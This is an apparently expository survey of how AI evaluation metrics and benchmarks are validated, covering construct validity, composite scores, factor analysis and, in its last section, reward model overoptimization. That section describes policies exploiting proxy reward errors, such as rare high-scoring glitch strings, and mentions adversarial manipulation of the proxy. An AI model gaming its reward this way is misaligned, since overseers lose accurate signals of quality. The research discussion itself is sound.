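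Even with thousands of ratings, the differences between the best metrics can be too small to detect. The eight best metrics on each set form 28 pairs. Using overall correlations and correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could separate 12 of these pairs on Polaris, 10 on Spica and one on Nebula. A developer whose new metric leads one of these tables by a point has usually not shown that it is better than the second-ranked metric.

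### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Under the model so far, each answer has one true quality, which raters judge with some bias and noise. But sometimes the question allows more than one reasonable rating. A comment may be toxic if its author meant it and harmless if it was a joke between friends, and a careful rater without that context could defend either label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because one rater can find both labels reasonable.

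Most rating tasks use forced choice, so a rater who would accept either label still has to pick one. Suppose 20 percent of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 50 percent think it can only be called not toxic, and 30 percent would accept either. If this last group splits evenly, 35 percent of the ratings will be "toxic", even though half of the raters consider that label reasonable. The result would also be 35 percent if 35 percent of raters were sure the comment was toxic and the rest were sure it wasn't.

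Raters can be asked for every label they find reasonable (a response set) instead of a single label (a forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task has an option for every possible combination of reasonable labels. For a yes-or-no question, this could be a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever they find both answers reasonable. Without such options, keeping the full distribution of forced choices instead of just the majority label doesn't recover the response sets.

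Forced choice can make the wrong AI judge look best. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, people consider 30 borderline and label them "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A identifies the same 30 as borderline but labels them "toxic" when forced, so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Judge B never identifies a comment as borderline. It labels all 30 "not toxic" and gets ten of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees with people on 90. With response sets, A matches people on all 100 comments and B on 60. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be read as toxic needs A, but B would score higher in the standard validation.

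People tend to label borderline cases "not toxic", and here that tendency acts like a bias the raters share. New raters with the same tendency would favour B again.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge selected by forced-choice validation performed 31 percent worse than the one selected with response sets. An earlier draft, which tested eight models and found a maximum loss of 30 percent, gives an example from a toxicity task. Forced-choice validation ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh, but validation with response sets ranked Mistral Small first.

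These losses are measured against response sets, which is reasonable if the people who use the judge will decide how to treat borderline cases. A company that only wants to predict which label its own moderators will pick has less reason to use response sets, because the moderators' habits are part of what it wants to predict. Response sets also don't remove other errors that raters share. If every rater misses a coded insult, they will all leave "toxic" out of the set.

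### Labels made by damaging text on purpose

If human raters share biases, a developer might try to validate metrics without human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) propose using synthetic labels instead. They take a reference text, such as a correct translation, and instruct a language model to damage its meaning to a set degree. Level 0 is a paraphrase, and level 5 contains severe fabrications. A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts, so they use its correlation with the damage level in place of its correlation with human ratings.

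To check the method, they ranked metrics by their agreement with damage levels and again by their agreement with human ratings. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the meta-correlation. They used seven families of metrics (each in several configurations), three language models to do the damage, and prompts with and without examples.

| Task | Meta-correlations |
|---|---|
| Questions about Czech topics, in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
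| Reading comprehension in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |

For news summaries, one language model reached 0.83 and another only 0.04. The method clearly works for the Czech questions, where rewording the prompt also made little difference. Eigler and colleagues warn that the Ukrainian result is partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, discards Cyrillic letters, so its scores for Ukrainian text are useless and any test will rank it near the bottom. Easy cases like this inflate the correlation, as they do with mismatched captions. Scores for different configurations of one metric also tend to rise and fall together, so the rankings contain less independent information than the number of entries suggests.

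The labels avoid the biases of human raters, but they depend on the language model following its instructions. Nobody has rated the texts to confirm that "level 3" is worse than "level 2", and the mistakes a model makes on request may differ from those that real systems make. A metric trained on artificially damaged text could also have an unfair advantage. BLEURT, one of the metrics tested, was trained this way before its developers fitted it to human ratings.

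Circularity can return in at least two ways. First, if the language model that damages the texts is related to a judge under test, the two may judge the severity of damage similarly. Eigler and colleagues consider this critical mainly when the same model does both jobs, which didn't happen in their experiment. Second, the meta-correlation treats the human ranking of metrics as correct. If the ratings favour metrics that share the raters' bias, a synthetic test without that bias would get a lower meta-correlation because it ranked the metrics correctly.

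Choosing the language model can also require human ratings. Qwen 3 without examples did best on the Czech questions, at 0.96, and worst on translation into Icelandic, at 0.27. Someone with a new task and no ratings cannot know which result to expect, and Eigler and colleagues accept that a small set of human ratings may still be necessary. But a developer who uses those ratings to pick the language model and prompt has fitted the synthetic test to them, and needs other ratings to find out how well the test works.

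## Whether the score measures the quality it is named after

If raters like long answers, a score called "helpfulness" can agree with new ratings only because it measures length. To rule this out, developers need to compare the score not just with helpfulness ratings but also with other measures, including some that should rise and fall with it and some that should not.

Cronbach and Meehl explain the reasoning with an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no defence until the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. The claim needs more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and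 at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, although a test of ambition probably would. The anxiety reading is credible because a theory of anxiety fits all these results, including the near-zero correlations. X doesn't have to match any one of the measures as if it were the right answer.

A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, and a helpfulness score that correlated at 0.95 with word count would be equally suspect.

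### Two qualities, two methods

Researchers cannot tell from this reasoning which correlations to compute. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to provide a practical procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods each and correlating all the resulting measures with one another. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement between measures of different qualities is discriminant evidence.

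Suppose the company asks raters to score helpfulness and accuracy separately, and also builds an automatic test of each. The helpfulness test is the share of scripted tasks that a simulated user can finish with the answer's help, and the accuracy test is the share of statements that match a reference text. A sound set of measures might give these correlations, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

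| | Helpfulness, raters | Accuracy, raters | Helpfulness, tests | Accuracy, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, raters | (0.81) | | | |
| Accuracy, raters | 0.42 | (0.81) | | |
| Helpfulness, tests | 0.56 | 0.17 | (0.90) | |
| Accuracy, tests | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.26 | (0.90) |

The two convergent correlations, both 0.56, should be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the two correlations of 0.17, which are between different qualities measured by different methods, and the correlations of 0.42 and 0.26, which are between different qualities measured by the same method. The last condition is the hardest to meet because sharing a method raises correlations. For example, a rater who likes an answer tends to score it higher on every quality.

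Now suppose that all four measures mostly respond to length. Each rating correlates with length at 0.7, each test correlates with it at 0.8, and the measures have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their correlations with length:

| | Helpfulness, raters | Accuracy, raters | Helpfulness, tests | Accuracy, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, raters | (0.81) | | | |
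| Accuracy, raters | 0.49 | (0.81) | | |
| Helpfulness, tests | 0.56 | 0.56 | (0.90) | |
| Accuracy, tests | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | (0.90) |

A composite of the two tests would measure length. A company that checked only whether its tests agreed with its raters would miss this, because the convergent correlations are still 0.56. But the helpfulness test correlates as strongly with rated accuracy as with rated helpfulness, and even more strongly with the accuracy test.

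Fluency could produce the same pattern. To find out whether length or fluency is responsible, the company can add word count and a fluency measure to the matrix, or compare only answers of equal length. In this example, the correlations would disappear in the equal-length comparison. In real data that comparison is harder to interpret, because useful steps can make an answer both longer and better.

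*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the three checks to language models playing people with assigned personalities. It measured six facets of personality and compared three pairs of methods for each of 20 combinations of model and way of constructing the persona, which made 360 tests, each on 75 personas. The convergent correlation averaged 0.73 and was significantly above zero in 99 percent of tests, but only 68 percent passed all three checks. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst, which is not surprising, since a widely used personality inventory puts both under the same broad trait. The average correlation alone would not have shown these failures.

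Many studies stop at convergent evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 of them, reported no validation at all in eight, and checked only one aspect of validity in 28 of the other 42. AI leaderboards usually offer even less to compare. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes a standard leaderboard as measuring a single quality with a single method, and proposes a matrix to separate what a model can do from its sensitivity to prompt wording.

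The matrix works only if the methods are really different. A language model judge fitted to the raters' scores would reproduce the biases the raters share, and its agreement with them would look like convergence.

### Stated weights and effective weights

Even when each component measures what it should, the total may not. Accuracy has the largest weight in the chatbot index, which suggests that it matters most. Whether it does depends on how much each component varies. Suppose nearly all the answers are accurate but their lengths differ widely, and that the three components are uncorrelated:

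| Component | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.30 | 70% |

The index mostly ranks answers by brevity, with which it correlates at 0.84. Its correlation with accuracy is only 0.35. The last column contains the effective weights. If the components are correlated, the effective weight of component $k$ is

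$$\frac{w_k \operatorname{cov}(q_k, S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)},$$

and the effective weights still add up to 1.

AutoMetrics (Ryan et al.) first divides each component by its standard deviation, which removes the effect of unequal spreads but not the effect of correlations between components. Suppose all three components have the same spread, but accuracy and brevity correlate at −0.5 because accurate answers need more words. Brevity has a stated weight of 0.2, yet it correlates with the index at −0.09, so shorter answers score slightly lower on average.

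Another drawback of standardising is that a score's meaning depends on the sample. If the company adds a very inaccurate chatbot to the comparison, the spread of accuracy grows and each point of accuracy adds less to the composite score.

In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli compared stated weights with each variable's actual influence in several well-known indices and found that the two seldom matched. Stated weights instead set the rate at which one component can be traded for another. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity on their original scales, an answer can make up for losing 0.1 of accuracy by gaining 0.25 of brevity, however much either component varies.

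### High components that hide a failure

Those exchange rates stay the same however bad an answer gets. An answer with an accuracy of 0.2 and perfect clarity and brevity scores 0.60, the same as an answer with 0.6 on all three. One alternative is a weighted geometric mean,

$$S = \prod_k q_k^{w_k},$$

which gives the inaccurate answer 0.45 and leaves the balanced one at 0.60. This formula has its own fault. Any component at zero brings the total to zero, so a long answer with a brevity of 0 would score nothing even if it were the only correct one. A hard minimum avoids this, because designers can apply it to accuracy alone.

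Fitting these formulas to ratings may not help designers choose between them. If all 60 rated answers were fairly accurate, the ratings can't show how people would rate a clear, brief answer that is mostly wrong.

### Components that define a quality or reflect it

Suppose a developer measures fluency with three questions: whether the grammar is correct, whether the sentences connect, and whether the wording sounds natural. If fluency is a single quality that influences all three answers, the answers should correlate, and dropping one question should make the measurement noisier without changing what it measures. Statisticians call such components reflective. Formative components, by contrast, together define the quality. If the developer defines a good response as accurate, clear and brief, dropping brevity changes the definition. These components need not correlate, because a response can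 be accurate without being brief.

Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox explained in 1991 why the two cases need different tests. A common test for reflective components is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the components correlate. For three standardised components with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it equals $3\bar r/(1+2\bar r)$. An average correlation of 0.6 gives 0.82, and 0.1 gives 0.25. An alpha of 0.25 would suggest that the fluency questions are an unreliable measure. But alpha doesn't apply to the company's index, so a higher alpha would be no reason to drop brevity.

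If the components are formative, the company instead has to argue that nothing important is missing, check each component on its own, and test whether the total relates to outside measures as expected. Factor analysis assumes reflective components, so a poor fit is not evidence against a formative index.

*Measuring what Matters* found that 61.2 percent of language model benchmarks treat the quality they test as a composite of several abilities, while 36.5 percent treat it as a single whole. It therefore recommends measuring those abilities separately.

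### Testing whether a ranking depends on the designer's choices

Data can't settle every choice in a formative index, so designers should find out how much the choices matter. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), addresses this problem for indices that rank countries. It recommends an uncertainty analysis followed by a sensitivity analysis.

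For the uncertainty analysis, the designers list every choice for which they had a reasonable alternative: which components to include, how to fill in missing values, how to put components on one scale, how to weight them, and whether to use a sum or a geometric mean. They then draw combinations of these choices at random, often thousands of times, and recompute the ranking each time. The result is a range of ranks for each country. One summary is the average number of places that the $M$ countries move from their published ranks:

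$$\bar R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \left|\text{rank}_{\text{published}}(c) - \text{rank}_{\text{new}}(c)\right|.$$

The sensitivity analysis then shows which choices cause the movement. For a choice $X_i$ and a country's rank $R$, the designers compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[R \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

which is the share of the variation in rank that would disappear, on average, if they settled that choice and left the others open.

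The chatbot index needs only a small calculation. Suppose it compares three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

B beats C on every component, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order. B's lead over A depends on the weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A wins by 0.82 to 0.79. If every possible weighting were equally likely, B would beat A five times in six. Leaving out brevity and scaling up the other two weights also puts A first. The company can defend the claim that C is worse than B, but whether B is the best chatbot depends on how much its customers care about brevity.

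StoreBench recomputed its ranking under two other weightings, but this varied only one of these choices. Even a ranking that stays the same under all of them may measure the wrong quality. If every component mostly measured length, for example, changing the weights would hardly change the order.

### Sensitivity and stability

A more direct way to find out what affects a score is to change an answer in a known way and score it again. Ryan and colleagues did this with AutoMetrics. They had a language model devise ways to make outputs worse and apply them. They also applied a fixed, manually written list of changes that should not affect quality, such as rephrasing, reordering and swapping in synonyms.

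Ryan and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of $N$ outputs whose score falls when the output gets worse:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[s^{(i)}_{\text{worse}} < s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}\big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the score fell and 0 if it didn't. Stability measures how little the score moves when quality should stay the same:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}} - s^{(i)}_{\text{same}}\big|.$$

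Developers need both stability and sensitivity, since a score that gives every output 0.5 has a stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0. Stability is also easy to overrate. A score drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 0.5 but a stability of 0.67, and compressing any score into a narrower range raises its stability.

AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81.0 to 97.8 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for random scores. Its scores were also significantly more stable than random scores on all three tasks.

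One of the three tasks was travel planning, where AutoMetrics had failed to track human ratings when it ran on GPT-4o-mini. Detecting a damaged plan is evidently much easier than predicting which of two ordinary plans people will prefer. Sensitivity also ignores how far the score falls, so a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a drop of 0.5.

Like Eigler and colleagues' synthetic labels, the damage that a language model introduces deliberately may not resemble the mistakes that real systems make. AutoMetrics' judges could catch all of that damage and still miss a plan that schedules a museum visit for a day when the museum is closed.

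Ryan and colleagues present these tests as a version of Campbell and Fiske's convergent and discriminant evidence. The tests could be closer to the original if each change targeted one quality. The company could make one fact false in each of 50 answers without changing their length, and separately add 100 words of padding to each of the original answers. The accuracy component should fall only after the first change, and the clarity component only after the second. An index that actually measured length would change only when the padding was added.

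### What benchmark designers report

*Measuring what Matters* gives the best available picture of how often designers do any of this. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini helped narrow them to 522. The researchers tested this automatic step on 50 articles and found it fairly accurate. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each one.

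Of these articles, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmark measured, although almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity, even by a generous count that accepted claims that a design captured what users wanted. In 35.2 percent, the benchmark was compared with others for similar qualities, which could provide convergent evidence. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

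Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate (0.52). Individual percentages could therefore shift with other reviewers, but probably not enough to change the overall impression.

The review also found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format scores the same as one that gives the wrong answer. The researchers recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format, or allowing retries. In the terms of the matrix, either change would separate the quality from the method used to measure it.

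### Factor analysis of benchmark scores

With enough benchmarks, researchers can look for a whole pattern of convergent and discriminant correlations at once. Factor analysis supposes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores on many tests. If $x$ lists a model's scores and $f$ its abilities, then

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $L$ contains the loadings, which state how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is error specific to each test. Two mathematics benchmarks should load on the same ability, and a history quiz should not.

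Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to public results for 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. Every pair of subtasks correlated positively, at 0.64 on average. In the standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the subtasks shared. Scores on this factor rose with a language model's parameter count, so Kearns suspected that the factor was a proxy for size and not an ability.

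In Kearns's alternative, size influences the abilities, which in turn influence the scores. Kearns also transforms the scores because accuracy tends to rise with size along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then split into three main ones, which account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no information about size. It produced almost the same factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. The three factors are still related to size, which accounts for 55 percent of the variation in one of them, compared with 47 percent for the original dominant factor.

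The test on new subtasks is also inconclusive. Kearns left out each subtask in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict the highest-scoring models' results on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that summarises scores without separating out error. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one subtask about the order of events.

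The 19 subtasks cover many qualities but all use multiple choice, so some of their shared variance may come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not apply to other formats.

### How many independent models there are

Factor analysis needs many independent cases, and language models are a poor source of them. The first factor analysis of language models, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, had 29 models, and its factor model fitted poorly. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models but had only 591 after removing near-duplicates. Kearns kept nearly all of the 4,576 models on the leaderboard, dropping only those with missing results. Many of them are modified copies of the same few models, and the leaderboard has just 64 distinct architectures.

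If the 4,395 models were independent, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.52. With 64 independent cases, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.66. The number of independent cases is hard to determine, but counting every copy as a separate case makes the results look far more precise than they are.

Studies of commercial models have even fewer cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a multitrait-multimethod matrix from 25 models' answers to personality questionnaires. With 25 independent cases, the interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from 0.13 to 0.75, so the researchers could rarely show that a convergent correlation was higher than a discriminant one.

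Kearns also doubts that language models form a population the way people do. Companies may release only models that do well in their own tests, and the available models change quickly, so a factor found this year may not exist next year.

Developers of composite scores can partly avoid this problem by correlating measures across their thousands of answers. But a correlation across answers may not hold across chatbots. A single chatbot's longer answers may be less accurate because harder questions need more explanation, while more capable chatbots may write answers that are both longer and more accurate than those of other chatbots.

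### Starting with a theory of the quality

Researchers using factor analysis infer the abilities from the scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for starting instead with a theory of how a quality relates to other qualities and to things researchers can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a designer without a network has not said what the benchmark measures.

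The procedure has four steps, which Freiesleben illustrates with reasoning:

1. State which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or judging a logical argument, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Working memory should rise with it, and emotional intelligence should be independent of it.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check that it covers the task fairly, agrees with other benchmarks for the same task and predicts any practical result it is supposed to predict.
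3. Combine the task benchmarks into a weighted average and test whether its correlations with the other abilities match the theory.
4. If they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

Freiesleben prefers this to two rival accounts of validity. In the first, from psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to help designers work out what a complicated quality is. The second is Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the quality exists and causes the scores. It is unclear what would count as a "reasoning ability" existing inside a language model, since research on the internal workings of these models has mostly explained much narrower behaviour.

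Borsboom would answer that correlations are never enough, because a score can correlate with all the right things without measuring the quality. The second matrix above supports this concern, since length produced convergent correlations of 0.56. Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a valid score must at least show the correlations the theory predicts. Meeting this requirement doesn't establish validity, but it is enough to reject the length index, which fails the discriminant checks.

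Researchers also disagree about where the theory should come from. Freiesleben would begin with an established theory of human intelligence, since people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for humans. Kearns thinks this is misguided because models, unlike people, memorise test questions from training data and improve predictably with size. The evidence so far supports Kearns's view. Ilić and Gignac assigned benchmarks to abilities from the same human theory and could not get an acceptable fit until they dropped most of its distinctions between abilities.

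Model size also makes the third step harder. If larger models are better at nearly everything, reasoning scores will correlate with emotional intelligence scores across models even if both benchmarks are excellent. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between subtasks was still 0.48 after allowing for size. Freiesleben points out that researchers can easily run the same model on many more benchmarks, whereas psychologists struggle to bring people back for more tests. More benchmarks would extend the network, but they would not add independent models.

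The fourth step can make the validation circular again. When theory and data conflict, the correlations don't show which is wrong. Freiesleben thinks designers should usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But a designer who keeps adjusting the benchmarks and the theory until they match is fitting one to the other, much as a company fits weights to ratings. To find out whether the match is real, the designer has to write down the revised predictions and test them on models or answers not used in the revision.

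## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

A score can pass every test described so far and still fail once a developer uses it to choose outputs. Those tests use outputs produced without regard to the score. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring outputs, which may be so rare that a test set contains none of them.

Suppose a reward model ranks a chatbot's answers correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst 1 percent. Its accuracy on random held-out pairs is still about 98 percent, because only 2 percent of pairs combine one of the worst answers with an ordinary one. A developer then generates 148 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. For 77 percent of questions, at least one of the 148 will be among the worst 1 percent, so the developer will keep one of those. A random sample of 60 rated answers might miss the problem,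 because it has a 55 percent chance of containing none of the worst 1 percent.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the proxy is in the high-reward region. Earlier analyses dealt with the proxy's overall error.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in 1975. It doesn't predict how quickly this happens, or how much the measure helps before it does.

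### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse, because its strength depends only on n. Researchers measure how far it moves a policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original policy gives answer $y$ with probability $P_0(y)$ and the optimised one gives it with probability $P(y)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y P(y) \ln\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}.$$

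This is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave.

For best-of-n, let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Under the original policy, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of n makes an answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is the average of $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$ over the chosen answers. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of n is $-1/n$. Hence

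$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

provided no two answers tie. What the score measures makes no difference to this formula. Choosing the longest of 16 answers moves the policy exactly as far as choosing the most accurate of 16. The divergence also grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 answers to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### Gold reward models and the curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the divergence grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fitted to people's choices for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, set aside 10 percent of the pairs, and fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3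 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two formulas described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data.

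The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that is $d = 2$, or a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 answers:

| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

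The first 16 answers give 90 percent of the possible gain. After its peak, the gold score declines slowly and would not return to zero until $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers per question. Developers can't generate anywhere near that many, so best-of-n is fairly safe with these values.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps if nothing restrains it. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

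Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

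The main limit of the experiment is that a gold reward model is also a proxy. If the people who rated answers for InstructGPT shared a bias, the gold reward model learned that bias and rewarded it in its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their curves leave out this second source of over-optimisation. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a gold reward model could penalise a proxy's errors less than people would. The gold reward model's ratings were also consistent, unlike those of human raters. The curves are therefore better evidence of a general pattern than of the point at which over-optimisation would begin in a current model.

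*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

But quality doesn't always rise and then fall when a model is optimised against an imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n selects the same ones a perfect score would. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy.

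### When errors shrink the gains and when they reverse them

Ordinary noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. If a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5 respectively, then quality accounts for two-thirds of any difference in score on average. An answer that scores 3 points above average is therefore likely to be about 2 points better than average. Stronger selection still produces better answers, but the gain is a third smaller than the score suggests. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart in their classification of Goodhart effects. Because this effect can't make quality fall, Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that their curves needed another explanation.

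Rare, enormous errors are more dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. As a crude example, suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals true quality, except that a glitch adds between 100 and 100,000 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality.

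| Answers generated | Chance that a glitch decides the choice | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

With 5,000 answers, the developer almost always picks the one with the largest glitch, and that answer is no better in quality than one chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

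Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy writes a certain string one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by 100 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. By comparison, picking the better of two ordinary answers gives a divergence of 0.19.

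By contrast, they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. To find out which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were close to normally distributed. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. If a model wrote the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13, so exploiting the string would not be worthwhile. A stronger search might find strings that are more worthwhile to exploit.

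If the errors have light tails, the falling curves of 2022 probably mean that the errors depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, though they can't exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's own reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example of such dependence, a case of extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy learns to reward length. The optimised policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and beyond some point the extra length makes them worse. In causal Goodhart, length correlates with quality only because well-informed answers tend to be longer, so padding an answer raises the score without adding information. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

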